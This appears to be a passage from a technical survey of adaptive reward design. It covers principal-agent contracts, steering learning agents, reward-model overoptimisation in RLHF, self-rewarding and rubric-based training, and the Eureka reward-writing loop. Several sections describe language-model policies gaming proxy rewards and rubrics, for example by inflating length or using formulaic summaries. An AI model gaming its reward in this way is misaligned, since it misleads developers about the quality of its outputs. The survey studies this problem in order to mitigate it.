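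In one example, the agent's favourite route gives it 8 and the principal 2. A second route gives the agent 7 and the principal 3.5, and a third gives the agent 6 and the principal 5. With a budget of 1, the principal can put a bonus of 1 on the second route, which makes the agent indifferent between the first two, and collect 3.5. A bonus of 0.99 on that route changes nothing. With a budget of 2, the principal can move the agent to the third route and collect 5. The principal's gain therefore jumps when the budget reaches the bonus needed for a better route, and smaller increases have no effect. Two almost identical bonus schemes can also lead to very different behaviour, so methods such as implicit gradients often have no slope to follow.

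The problem is harder when chance affects where the agent ends up. Suppose the agent reaches one of three junctions with equal probability, and at each one the principal must cover the agent's full loss to get the action it wants. The losses are 6, 5 and 5, the principal's gains are 9, 7 and 7, and the budget is 10. The first junction offers the largest gain per unit of budget, but covering its loss leaves too little for either of the others. Covering the losses at the other two gives a combined gain of 14. This is the knapsack problem of choosing the most valuable set of items that fits a weight limit. Ben-Porat and colleagues use it to prove that budgeted reward shaping is NP-hard, which means that a fast algorithm for every case would also solve a large class of problems that no one knows how to solve quickly.

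They found fast approximations for two kinds of problem. One is a stochastic tree, where each state after the first has a single predecessor, though chance may decide which branch the agent takes. Their algorithm STAR works backwards from the end states and records the most the principal can get from each state with each possible share of the budget. The smallest bonuses that change the agent's actions leave it as well off in every state as it would be with no bonuses, so the bonus needed to change one action doesn't depend on those further down the tree. STAR does at least as well as the best scheme with budget $B$, but may spend up to $B(1+\alpha)$. A smaller $\alpha$ means less overspending and more computation.

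If actions have deterministic results, the principal can get the agent to follow any path that gives the agent at most $B$ less reward than its best path. There may be exponentially many paths, so a second algorithm, DFAR, rounds the rewards to multiples of $\varepsilon$ and drops any path when another is better for both the principal and the agent. Over $H$ steps, DFAR comes within $H\varepsilon$ of the best result for budget $B$, using a budget of $B+H\varepsilon$. On average over 10,000 random problems, it did better than this guarantee, and finer rounding brought it closer to the optimum, which could be checked by trying every path because the problems were small.

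### Paying for outcomes when actions are hidden

An employer may see whether a project succeeded but not how hard the employee worked. In *Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Ivanov, Dütting and colleagues (2024) study contracts for this situation. In each state, the principal offers a non-negative payment for each possible outcome. The agent sees the offer and chooses an action, which affects the probability of each outcome. The payment comes out of the principal's reward.

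Hiding the action raises the price of steering. In their example, a costly action takes 0.8 from the agent and produces a good outcome nine times in ten. A free action produces it one time in ten. The good outcome is worth $14/9$ to the principal, so the costly action brings it 1.4 on average. If the principal could see the action, it could pay 0.8 for it and keep 0.6. If it sees only the outcome, its payment $x$ for a good outcome must satisfy

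$$0.9x-0.8\ge 0.1x$$

The smallest such payment is 1. The principal then keeps 0.5 on average, and the agent gains 0.1 because it could have taken the free action and still sometimes collected the payment by luck.

The example has two steps, and using the same contract at both earns the principal 1 in total. A principal that could make binding threats would do slightly better by announcing that it will pay nothing in the second step if the first outcome is bad. This gives the agent an extra reason to work in the first step, so a payment of 0.9 is enough there, and the principal's total rises to about 1.06. (Ivanov and colleagues give 1.04, but they leave out the good outcomes that still happen by luck after a bad first step.) However, one time in ten the agent works, has bad luck and is punished, and by then the principal would also be better off offering the usual contract. Ivanov and colleagues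 therefore look for a subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which each side acts in its own best interests from every state onward and so never relies on a threat it would regret carrying out.

Their procedure starts with contracts that pay nothing. In each repetition, it works out how the agent would respond to any offer, given the current plan for later contracts, and then finds the principal's best contracts given those responses. In a problem with $T$ steps, it reaches a subgame-perfect equilibrium in at most $T+1$ repetitions. The contracts for the last step become correct first, then those for the step before, and so on back to the first step. Each repetition also brings the principal's estimated values closer to the correct ones, so stopping early still gives partly correct contracts. In problems with no last step, the procedure may never converge.

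For larger problems, neural networks estimate the value of each action to the principal and to the agent. A linear program then finds the lowest expected payment that makes the agent prefer the chosen action. Errors in the estimates could leave this payment slightly too low, which a small extra payment can correct. Ivanov and colleagues call this nudging. In random decision trees, the learned contracts came within 1–2% of the best possible result even without nudging, although they recommended the best action in only about 90% of states.

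The Coin Game, played on a seven-by-seven grid, was a harder test. Each agent earned a reward of 1 for a coin of its own colour and 0.2 for one of the other colour. The principal wanted to maximise the two agents' combined reward, and its contracts had to make each recommended action best whatever the other agent did. The principal matched the best possible combined reward and paid out just over 30% of that amount. Ivanov and colleagues then trained new agents from scratch against the finished contracts. These agents followed 80–90% of the recommendations, and their combined reward stayed close to the best possible. A simpler scheme that spent the same amount topping up the agents' rewards in a fixed proportion did much worse.

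This is stronger evidence than a test on the agents used in training. But the principal had access to the original agents' value estimates while learning the contracts, and on a smaller grid it needed a form of nudging to do well. Its objective also gave payments a tenth of the weight it gave the agents' reward, so a principal that gave payments full weight might choose to pay less and accept a worse outcome.

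### When payments can shrink to nothing

*Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* (Zhang, Farina and colleagues, 2023) makes a weaker assumption about the agents, which is that they are no-regret learners. A learner's regret after $T$ rounds is how much more it would have earned by playing the best single strategy throughout. A no-regret learner's regret grows more slowly than $T$, so its average regret per round shrinks to zero. Many learning algorithms have this property, and the principal doesn't need to know which one the agents use.

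The principal watches several such learners play a game repeatedly and wants them to reach a particular equilibrium. A fixed total budget isn't enough for this, though with unlimited spending the principal could pay for the actions it wanted. Suppose two players are at a poor equilibrium. Whenever an offer from the principal would break up that equilibrium, the players can respond in a way that collects more than half a unit between them. A budget of $B$ therefore runs out after fewer than $2B$ such rounds, and the players return to the poor equilibrium for good. Any regret from those rounds is a fixed amount, whereas a typical no-regret learner's regret may grow with $\sqrt T$.

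Payments whose average shrinks to zero can succeed, because the principal can promise large payments that it rarely has to make. In a normal-form game, where everyone moves once and at the same time, let all payoffs lie between 0 and 1. The principal pays each player as follows:

- It pays $\alpha$ if the player and everyone else take their target actions.
- It pays $1+\alpha$ if the player takes its target action but someone else does not.
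- It pays nothing if the player does not take its target action.

The target action is now better for each player by at least $\alpha$, whatever the others do. If the others play their target actions, the player's target action was already a best response, and it now earns an extra $\alpha$. If someone else deviates, the payment of $1+\alpha$ outweighs anything the player could gain by deviating too. Each round a player spends off target therefore adds at least $\alpha$ to that player's regret. No-regret learners play few such rounds, so the principal seldom has to pay $1+\alpha$.

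A smaller $\alpha$ makes an ordinary round cheaper, but players then learn to avoid mistakes more slowly. Zhang and colleagues balance the two effects. With $n$ players whose regret is at most $R(T)$, they set

$$\varepsilon=\frac{4nR(T)}{T},\qquad\alpha=\sqrt\varepsilon$$

Once $T$ is large enough that $\alpha\le1$, the theorem bounds each player's average payment and the directness gap by $2\sqrt\varepsilon$. The directness gap is the total difference between how often each outcome occurs and how often it would occur if everyone always played the target. If regret grows with $\sqrt T$, this bound shrinks in proportion to $T^{-1/4}$.

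With two players and $R(T)=\sqrt T$, the bound falls slowly, from about 0.18 after a million rounds to about 0.018 after ten billion. The limit on total spending grows in proportion to $T^{3/4}$.

The average payment can fall to zero only because the target is already an equilibrium, as mutual cooperation is in Stag Hunt. In the Prisoner's Dilemma that Baumann and colleagues used, a principal that can pay but not fine players would have to pay each one at least 1 per round indefinitely to keep both cooperating.

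Steering is harder in games with several moves if the principal sees only the moves the players actually make. The principal may have to pay for good behaviour in a situation that rarely arises, and the rarer the situation, the larger the payment has to be. Zhang and colleagues prove that no fixed cap on the payment per round works for all such games. Steering succeeds if the cap can grow in proportion to $T^{1/8}$, but average payments and the directness gap then shrink only as $T^{-1/8}$.

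### Learning what the players want

*Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (2025) points out that most of this work assumes the principal knows the players' payoffs. Its method learns them from how no-regret players respond to payments and signals. Yorulmaz and Başar (2026), in *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games*, extend this approach to games with several moves and steer the players while learning their payoffs. Their principal tests two payment levels for an action and watches how often the player takes it. If the player usually takes the action, the payment is probably high enough. Each pair of tests cuts the range of possible prices for the action to at most 25/32 of its previous width.

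As the estimates improve, the principal uses them to recommend actions and pays players for following them. Yorulmaz and Başar prove that the directness gap shrinks roughly as $T^{-1/4}$ and average payments roughly as $T^{-1/8}$. The players also approach the equilibrium that is best for the principal, which resolves a question Zhang and colleagues left open. However, the principal labels its tests and steering rounds, and the proof assumes that players learn separately under each label. Players that carried habits from one test to the next could give misleading answers. The experiments cover only small games, Stag Hunt and Kuhn poker.

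For large populations, *Steering No-Regret Agents in MFGs under Model Uncertainty* (2025) gives a method for a principal that does not know exactly how the population behaves. The total cost and the total distance from the target grow roughly as $T^{5/6}$, so both averages shrink roughly as $T^{-1/6}$. Part of the payment cancels the agents' own reward, and there may be a cheaper way to handle that reward.

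### Profiting from how an agent learns

As the two-action example showed, a principal can profit from how slowly an agent unlearns. Guruganesh, Kolumbus and colleagues (2024), in *Contracting with a Learning Agent*, study this with mean-based learners, which favour actions that have earned the most in total so far. Many common learning algorithms work this way. In their example, a success is worth 1 to the principal, and the agent has three actions:

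| Action | Cost to the agent | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Idle | 0 | 0 |
| Moderate effort | 1/6 | 1/2 |
| Full effort | 1/2 | 1 |

The best fixed contract earns the principal 1/3 per round, either by paying 1/3 per success for moderate effort or 2/3 for full effort. The principal does better by paying slightly over 2/3 per success for half the rounds and then nothing. In the first half, the agent makes a full effort and gains about 1/6 per round. After the payments stop, moderate effort still has the best record, because it loses only 1/6 per round while full effort loses 1/2. The agent therefore keeps making a moderate effort without pay, and by the end of the game it has lost about everything it gained. The principal earns an average of 5/12 per round, a quarter more than with the best fixed contract.

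The agent has almost no regret in the usual sense, because constant idleness or constant moderate effort would also have earned it about zero, and constant full effort would have lost money. But it would have gained $T/12$ by idling in every round where it made a moderate effort. A no-swap-regret learner also keeps this kind of missed gain small. Against such a learner, no changing contract does better than the best fixed one.

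Guruganesh and colleagues call this a "free-fall" contract. They prove that a contract of this form is optimal against a mean-based learner whenever the principal pays a fixed share of the project's value. The early payments can be generous enough to leave both sides much better off than under the best fixed contract. The principal must also know how many rounds the game will last. If it knows only a range, its guaranteed advantage shrinks, and almost disappears when the range is wide enough.

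An agent's designer can prevent some of this exploitation by choosing a different learning algorithm. *Learning vs. Optimizing Players in Budgeted Games* (2026) gives one for a learner with a limited budget. Over $T$ rounds against this algorithm, an opponent can earn at most $T$ times its Stackelberg value, plus an amount that grows only with $\sqrt T$. The Stackelberg value is roughly what the opponent could earn per round by committing to a strategy in advance.

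### An agent that hides its type

An agent can exploit a learning principal too. A worker who finds a task easy may call it difficult so that the employer learns to offer more. In *Learning to Lead* (Wu, Zhong and Yang, 2025), the agent has a private type in each round that affects both sides' rewards. The agent reports a type, truthfully or not, and then takes an action that the principal can't see. It knows the principal's algorithm and plans ahead, while the principal sees only the reports, the outcomes and its own rewards.

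To make lying less worthwhile, the principal waits before using what it learns. If a report can't affect the principal's offers for the next $\ell$ rounds, an agent with discount factor $\gamma$ and rewards of size at most $M$ will give up no more than

$$\frac{2M\gamma^{\ell}}{1-\gamma}$$

in the current round to influence later offers. With $M=1$ and $\gamma=0.9$, a delay of 94 rounds brings this below 0.001. With $\gamma=0.999$, it takes about 14,500 rounds. The method therefore depends on the agent being less patient than the principal.

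Delay removes most of the reason to manipulate later offers, but an agent may still gain from a false report in the current round. The principal therefore looks for offers under which each type of agent does at least as well by reporting truthfully as by claiming to be another type. Wu and colleagues prove that this restriction doesn't lower the principal's best expected reward, because for any set of offers under which agents lie, there is another set under which they report truthfully and the principal expects the same reward.

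The principal doesn't know the agent's preferences, so it estimates them with a form of binary search on the reports. It then chooses offers with a margin for error, so that small estimation errors don't make lying worthwhile. The principal's total loss relative to the best truthful scheme grows with $\sqrt T$, apart from logarithmic factors.

### When both sides are still learning

In *Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning* (Helou, 2026), the principal and the agent both learn as they interact. The principal first estimates the smallest payment that will get the agent to take each action in each state. To do this, it offers a fixed payment for an action throughout a batch of episodes, counts how often the agent takes that action, and raises or lowers the payment accordingly. It then uses ordinary reinforcement learning to decide which actions to pay for.

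The least a principal can pay for an action is what the agent loses by taking it instead of its favourite action. Over an episode, these payments add up to the difference between the agent's best possible return and its return from the behaviour the principal buys. Because the agent's best possible return is fixed, a principal paying these minimum prices earns more only when the two sides' combined reward goes up, so even a selfish principal maximises that combined reward.

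Helou proves that the average combined reward approaches the best possible if the agent's regret grows slowly enough and exploration takes it to every state often enough. The regret condition rules out an agent that keeps turning down good offers to push up later prices, which Wu and colleagues allow for. Helou also simulated an agent that could reach its goal quickly by polluting or take a cleaner detour. A subsidy for the detour reduced pollution and raised the combined reward. But the subsidy was fixed in advance, so the simulation supports using payments in general and doesn't test the method for learning prices.

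### What the principal must know

| Result | What the principal must know | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Ben-Porat and colleagues | Both sides' rewards and how the environment works | A result at or near the best for the budget, for slight overspending, in trees and deterministic problems |
| Ivanov and colleagues | The agent's value estimates during training | Subgame-perfect contracts within $T+1$ repetitions |
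| Zhang and colleagues, normal-form games | An equilibrium to aim for and a limit on regret | Average payments and directness gap shrink as $T^{-1/4}$ |
| Yorulmaz and Başar | The rules of the game, but not the players' payoffs | Directness gap shrinks as $T^{-1/4}$ and average payments as $T^{-1/8}$ |
| Guruganesh and colleagues | The agent's costs, its type of learning and the number of rounds | The highest profit from sharing the project's value with a mean-based learner |
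| Wu and colleagues | The possible types and actions | Total loss grows roughly with $\sqrt T$ |
| Helou | How fast the agent's regret can grow | Average combined reward approaches the best possible |

Helou's guarantee does not limit what the principal spends, because a payment moves reward from one side to the other and leaves the total unchanged. Zhang and colleagues do limit spending, but they let the principal choose the equilibrium, and their theorem does not require that equilibrium to be good for the players.

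## How are rewards adapted while a language model is trained?

Developers can give a language model any reward without giving anything up, so their difficulty is designing a good one. Training changes the language model's outputs, which makes the reward model's estimates less accurate. Many developers therefore change the reward during training.

Researchers use "adaptive" for two kinds of method. Some choose the reward for its effect on the policy, as in the bilevel problem. Others, including most recent methods for language models, only refit the reward to newer data, in the hope that a more accurate reward trains a better model.

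### Why a fixed reward model goes stale

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the problem using a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller proxy reward models on the gold model's labels for pairs of responses, optimised a policy against each proxy, and scored the policy's outputs with the gold model. The proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell.

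They measured how far the policy had moved by its KL divergence from the starting policy. This is zero when both give every response the same probability, and it grows as they diverge. Writing $d$ for its square root, they found that the gold score under reinforcement learning followed

$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

The coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model. The score peaks at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$, and further training lowers it. Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, so their peaks came later and were higher.

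Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in the gold score mainly to responses unlike any in the reward model's training data. Suppose longer answers were always better in that data. The reward model learns to reward length, and the policy then writes ever longer answers, past the point where length helps. Random errors in the proxy can't explain the fall. If the proxy's score were the gold score plus random noise, selecting for high scores would partly select for high noise, so the gold score would rise more slowly than the proxy's, but it would still rise.

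The same curve appears when another language model supplies the reward. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trained the open-weight model Qwen3-8B on medical questions, with GPT-4o mini checking each response against a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer. Every 20 steps, a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded Qwen3-8B's answers on a separate benchmark. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the weaker judge's score climbed to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell 22 points from its peak within 600 steps. The stronger judge also makes mistakes, but a constant bias would not explain the decline.

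A flawed reward doesn't always produce this pattern. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that adds the same constant to every true score, which makes every score wrong but leaves the ranking correct. Errors do the most damage among the best responses, because training pushes the policy towards whatever scores highest. According to the analysis in *Chasing the Tail* (2025), a proxy that ranks only the top tenth of responses correctly soon comes close to the best possible win rate, even if it misgrades the rest.

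### Retraining on fresh outputs

The most direct remedy is to repeat the RLHF cycle on the policy's latest outputs. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, studied this over four rounds. In each round, the latest policy wrote pairs of responses to 1,000 prompts, a gold model picked the better response in each pair, and a new reward model $r_{\phi}$ learned from those choices. The policy then trained for 6,000 steps on

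$$r_{\phi}(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{init}}(y\mid x)}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt and $y$ the response. The second term penalises moving away from $\pi_{\text{init}}$, the policy at the start of the round, and $\beta$ is now the weight on that penalty.

The models were small, with 410 million parameters in the policy, 70 million in the reward models and 7 billion in the gold model. In the first round, the gold score dropped below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200, but by the fourth round it stayed positive even at high divergence. Training each reward model on all the comparisons collected so far worked best. Averaging old and new reward models did no better than using the newest one, although it came close to the best method when the reward models had 160 million parameters. For most variants, the gains shrank after three rounds, and some over-optimisation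 remained.

These gains could come from having more comparisons or from having fresher ones. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, put a limit on what more comparisons can do. In their model, true rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$. A policy trained on $M$ comparisons, with a KL divergence of at most $K$, can improve on the starting policy by at most

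$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $p$ is the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. With $p=1$, going from 1,000 to 4,000 comparisons raises the data limit by only about 9%. Experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons fitted the predicted shape closely. But the theorem assumes that someone chooses the pairs without knowing anything about their rewards. Retraining breaks this assumption, because the new pairs come from a policy that earlier rounds have already improved. Wolf and colleagues also trained reward models on only the newest 1,000 comparisons, the same number as in round one, and these also prevented the collapse. Freshness therefore helps on its own, and keeping the older data helps further.

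Gao and colleagues had predicted larger gains. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same, splitting a distance $d$ into $k$ rounds of $d/k$ raises the gold score by $\beta d\log k$. The peak score and the distance at which it occurs are both multiplied by $k$, so four rounds would quadruple the gain. This prediction assumes that each round continues from the previous round's policy. When Wolf and colleagues did this, the policy over-optimised again in the second round and never recovered. Restarting every round from the original policy was more reliable, but it gives up the distance already covered.

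Retraining fits each new reward model to labelled pairs but, unlike PARL, does not account for how the new reward will change the policy.

Some more elaborate methods have the same limitation. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) uses meta-learning to help the reward model keep distinguishing between responses as the policy changes. Before each ordinary update, the reward model takes a step that widens the differences between its scores for the current policy's responses to the same prompt. The meta-learning involves only the reward model's own updates, not the policy's learning. *Evidence-Augmented Policy Optimization with Reward Co-Evolution for Long-Context Reasoning* (2026) fine-tunes the reward model on its own judgments that agree with the final outcome, which avoids the need for new human labels.

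### A model that rewards itself

In self-rewarding training, which Yuan and colleagues proposed in 2024, a language model writes responses, scores them and trains on the results. Because the same model does both the writing and the scoring, the reward changes whenever the policy does. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) also has the model judge its own judgments, which trains its judging as well as its writing. This raised the win rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark from 22.9% to 39.4%. The training still needed some outside control, and in the first iteration the researchers discarded pairs in which the preferred response was longer than 2,500 characters.

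Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, analyse a simplified version in which the reward is the log-probability that the model gives to its own response:

$$r_t(y\mid x)=\log\pi_t(y\mid x)$$

Each round maximises this reward minus a penalty for moving away from the current model. If $\nu$ is the weight on the penalty, the exact solution is

$$\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x)\propto\pi_t(y\mid x)^{\,1+1/\nu}$$

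so each round makes likely responses likelier. Suppose the model gives one answer with probability 0.6 and another with 0.4, and $\nu=1$. The first answer's probability rises to 0.69 after one round, 0.84 after two and 0.96 after three. This happens whether the answer is right or wrong.

Fu and colleagues measure a model's starting point by $\kappa$, the average of one over the probability of its most likely response. They prove that in some hard cases, a single round based on $n$ samples fails at a rate of at least order $\sqrt{\kappa\log|\Pi|/n}$, where $|\Pi|$ is the number of candidate policies and failure means giving the top response a probability of at most one half. For a 100-token response in which the likeliest token has a probability of 0.9 at each step, $\kappa$ is about 38,000, so one round can need a great many samples. Over repeated rounds, the influence of the starting point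 shrinks exponentially, and the remaining error shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt n$.

The theorem explains how a model becomes consistent, which is useful if its top answers are usually right, but it doesn't show that the answers improve. It also assumes that the model's confidence in its top response, and that response's lead over the second-ranked one, stay above fixed minimums in every round. This rules out some potential instability. The reward comes from the current policy, and no step selects it for its effect on what the next policy learns.

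### Reshaping the score

A developer can also leave the reward model unchanged and transform its score, most commonly with a KL penalty. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, the penalty acted like early stopping. The policy ended nearer its starting point, but its gold score at any given distance from that point was no better.

Another option is to bound the score, for example with a sigmoid, which squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1. Raising a response's score from 5 to 10 then adds less than 0.007 to its reward, so the policy gains little from extreme scores. Bounding keeps the ranking the same, so it doesn't affect a system that only picks the best of several responses. It may also do little under GRPO, a widely used variant of PPO. GRPO samples a group of responses to each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward and divides by its standard deviation. If all the scores in a group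 are high, this division magnifies the small differences again.

Chu (2026), in *Meta-Learned Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, learns the transformation. The method, MeRLa, adds a shaping term $F$ to the score of an ordinary reward model:

$$\hat r(x,y)=r_{\text{base}}(x,y)+0.3\,F(x,y)$$

$F$ is a network with fewer than a million parameters. Its inputs are numerical summaries of the prompt and the response, computed by a frozen copy of the starting model. When Chu took the summaries from the policy being trained instead, the final win rate fell from 90.8% to 87.1%.

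Chu describes the method as bilevel, with an inner loop that runs RLHF on individual tasks and an outer loop that improves the shaping term across them. The published algorithm has no such inner loop. Its first phase takes preferred and rejected responses from 64 tasks and adjusts $F$ to minimise, for each task,

$$L_{\text{task}}+0.05\,L_{\text{ent}}+0.1\,L_{\text{con}}$$

$L_{\text{task}}$ is the usual Bradley–Terry loss, applied to the shaped reward. $L_{\text{ent}}$ falls as the rewards in a batch become more spread out, and $L_{\text{con}}$ penalises departures from a potential-based form. No policy trains in this phase, so the loss can't depend on what a policy would learn from the reward. In the second phase, Chu freezes $F$ and trains the policy, so the reward isn't updated while the policy trains.

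Chu also argues that shaping leaves the best policy unchanged, because $F$ approximates a sum of potential differences over the tokens of the response:

$$F(x,y)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[\gamma\,\Phi(x,y_{\le t})-\Phi(x,y_{<t})\big]$$

With $\gamma=1$, everything cancels except the final potential minus the starting potential. The starting potential is the same for every response to a prompt. Setting the final potential to zero is the usual way to meet Bahrpeyma's condition for tasks that end, but Chu doesn't do this, so the final potential can differ between responses. Suppose the base reward is 1.0 for response A and 0.9 for response B, and the potential is 0 at the start, 0 at the end of A and 1 at the end of B. The shaping term has the required form, but the shaped rewards are 1.0 for A and 1.2 for B, so the best response changes from A to B.

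Setting the final potential to zero would restore the guarantee, but $F$ would then be the same for every response to a prompt, and GRPO would subtract it out. With $\gamma$ slightly below 1, the intermediate potentials do not fully cancel in the sum, and they also depend on the response. Chu reports that $L_{\text{con}}$ fell to 0.0034. This is weak evidence, because with $\gamma=1$ any score for a whole response fits the potential-based form up to a constant for each prompt. Even if the guarantee held, it would only preserve the best policy under the base reward model, and that policy may exploit the model's errors.

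MeRLa nevertheless did better than the fixed reward in every comparison. The table gives length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2 over three runs. DAPO is a later variant of GRPO.

| Training algorithm | Fixed reward | With MeRLa |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 78.6% | 85.2% |
| GRPO | 84.3% | 90.8% |
| DAPO | 86.9% | 90.8% |

With GRPO, accuracy on the MATH benchmark rose from 44.5% to 53.4%. Win rate rose less when the base reward was better, by 4.2 points with a reward model that scored each reasoning step and by 3.5 points with an ensemble of five reward models.

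The cause of these gains is unclear. $F$ is in effect a second reward model fitted to preference pairs, but Chu does not compare it with the natural control, an ordinary reward model given the same extra fitting. The entropy term should spread rewards out, but the shaped rewards had a smaller standard deviation than the base model's (0.35 against 0.80). All the experiments use Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Chu reports a 61.0% win rate for this model before training, while *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* reports 22.9%, so Chu's scores are not comparable with those in other work.

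### Choosing among several rewards

A developer with several imperfect rewards can let an algorithm decide which to use at each stage. Pasunuru, Guo and Bansal did this in *DORB* (2020), for models that write questions or turn data into text. They treated the choice as a bandit problem, named after a gambler choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts. The algorithm picks reward $i$ with probability $p_i$, trains the model on it for a while and measures the gain $g$ in the model's performance. It then updates the weight on that reward:

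$$w_i\leftarrow w_i\exp\!\Big(\frac{\varepsilon g}{Np_i}\Big),\qquad p_i=(1-\varepsilon)\frac{w_i}{\sum_j w_j}+\frac{\varepsilon}{N}$$

There are $N$ rewards, and $\varepsilon$ keeps the algorithm trying all of them. Dividing by $p_i$ corrects for how rarely it tries some of them.

DORB chooses rewards by trial and error, based on how well the model performs after training on each one, and needs no derivatives. But it can choose only from rewards that have already been written, and it evaluates each one only by the gain in the round in which it was used.

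### Rubrics that change during training

A rubric also combines several rewards. The training reward is usually the weighted share of its criteria that a response satisfies:

$$R(x,y)=\frac{\sum_k w_k s_k(x,y)}{\sum_k w_k}$$

where $s_k$ is 1 if the judge marks criterion $k$ as satisfied and 0 otherwise. Many criteria are generic, such as "well-organized". A policy that opens every answer with a tidy bulleted summary can satisfy that one on every prompt, whatever the content.

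Rubric Dropout removes a random 30 to 50% of the criteria from the reward at every training step but keeps at least three. All responses to a prompt are scored on the same reduced rubric, so GRPO can still compare them. With half the criteria dropped, the average score from the stronger judge over steps 400 to 600 rose from 28.2% to 30.1% on the medical benchmark and from 50.4% to 57.4% on the science benchmark.

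Dropout slowed the decline but didn't prevent it. On the science questions, the score fell 16.4 points from its peak with dropout and 21.5 without it, and the peaks were only slightly higher with dropout. A developer who occasionally checks the policy with a stronger judge could stop training at the peak and score higher than any of these runs did at step 600. Dropout also isn't adaptive, because the choice of criteria doesn't depend on the policy or on new data. Yang and colleagues compared it with POW3R, which gives more weight to the criteria that best separate the current responses. POW3R does respond to the policy, but it scored lower than training on the unchanged rubric.

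Other methods write new criteria. *EvoRubrics* (2026) points out that a rubric can be too strict early in training, when every response fails it. Under GRPO, a group of responses with identical scores has no effect on the policy, so the rubric also stops helping once every response passes. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) adds criteria during training. OpenAI's o3-mini compares eight pairs of responses and turns the differences into new criteria. Qwen-2.5-7B did better when trained this way than when trained with fixed human-written rubrics or a single overall score from a judge. The evaluation used a fixed set of rubrics with none of the new criteria, so adding criteria could not make the test easier. Meta Policy Optimization (2025) instead uses another language model to monitor training and revise the judge's prompt.

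In the most recent work, the rubric writer is itself a learner:

- *EvoRubrics* trains it against the policy at every training step.
- *EvoLM* (2026) uses a single Qwen3-8B model as both policy and rubric writer, with a judge of only 1.7 billion parameters.
- *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) sorts each group of responses by how informative its rewards are. Groups with clear differences in reward train the policy. Groups that the rubric fails to separate train the rubric writer, and groups of near-identical responses don't affect the policy.
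- *ARCO* (2026), which is for agents that act over many steps, trains an evaluator to give each step a score so that the scores add up to the final outcome. A penalty keeps its rubrics close to ordinary language, because otherwise it could reduce its error by writing meaningless text.

These methods follow the policy more closely than retraining does, but they still fit the reward to the policy's current responses. A criterion can separate those responses perfectly and have nothing to do with quality. For example, "gives exactly three examples" might split a group of responses in half, but training on it would only teach the model to give three examples. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) warns that when the rubric and policy train together, they can reinforce each other's errors, the criteria can drift, and the whole process comes to depend on the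 evaluator.

Testing the judge on a fixed set of examples will not reveal such problems. *EvoRS* (2026) argues that developers should check a reward on the responses the policy produces during training, especially whether it distinguishes between responses to the same question. Even an independent judge can miss a loss of variety in the outputs. In one experiment in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), the gold judge scored a policy highly although 94% of its responses began with the same line. Judges that reasoned before scoring were also mostly worse at training policies than judges that scored immediately, possibly because their reasoning fitted the training examples but became unreliable as the policy changed.

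### Rewards judged by the policy they produce

Few methods for language models solve the bilevel problem, partly because doing so takes a lot of computation. For this reason, *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) formulates its task as bilevel but alternates between updating the reward and updating the policy instead of solving it in full.

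*A Hessian-Free Actor-Critic Algorithm for Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps the full problem but reduces the computation needed. It uses a penalty, as Shen and colleagues do, but updates the reward and the policy together in one loop. It also adds entropy regularisation and gradually reduces it, so the final reward suits an unregularised agent. The algorithm provably converges to a stationary point of the original problem. The experiments used a gridworld and a language model learning to write happy tweets, both far simpler than the medical and scientific questions on which Yang and colleagues measured reward hacking.

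## How do language models write and revise rewards for other learners?

A language model can also design rewards by writing a reward function as program code. A separate agent trains on that reward, and the language model then uses a summary of the results to revise the code. Singh and colleagues also tested each candidate reward on an agent, but they had to try 54,000 candidates. A language model can manage with a few hundred or fewer, because it starts with rough information about what a robot hand or a racing car should do.

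### The Eureka loop

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, gave this loop its best-known form. GPT-4 wrote the rewards, and the agents were simulated robots. The principal's objective was a fitness function $F$ that scores a trained policy, for example by whether a pair of robot hands managed to turn a cup. Each round has four steps:

1. GPT-4 receives a description of the task and the simulator's source code, and writes 16 reward functions.
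2. PPO trains an agent on each reward function that runs without errors.
3. $F$ scores the trained agents, and the program keeps the reward function that produced the best one.
4. The program lists the values of $F$ and of each reward component at several points in training, and GPT-4 uses this list to write 16 new versions of the best reward.

For each task, Ma and colleagues ran a five-round search five times, which took up to 400 training runs. This was practical because their simulator ran on graphics chips, which made training up to a thousand times faster.

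The list in step 4 matters because a single score doesn't show which part of a reward failed. When Ma and colleagues gave GPT-4 only the values of $F$, the average score on nine of the tasks fell by 28.6%.

They print one reward and its revision, for a robot hand that has to turn an object to a target orientation. The first version added the distance between the object and the nearest fingertip, so it paid the hand for keeping its fingers away. The revision corrected this by rewarding closeness. It also subtracted a new term, called an angular velocity penalty, whenever the object's speed of rotation $\omega$ was above 0.5:

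$$0.2\,e^{-5(\omega-0.5)}$$

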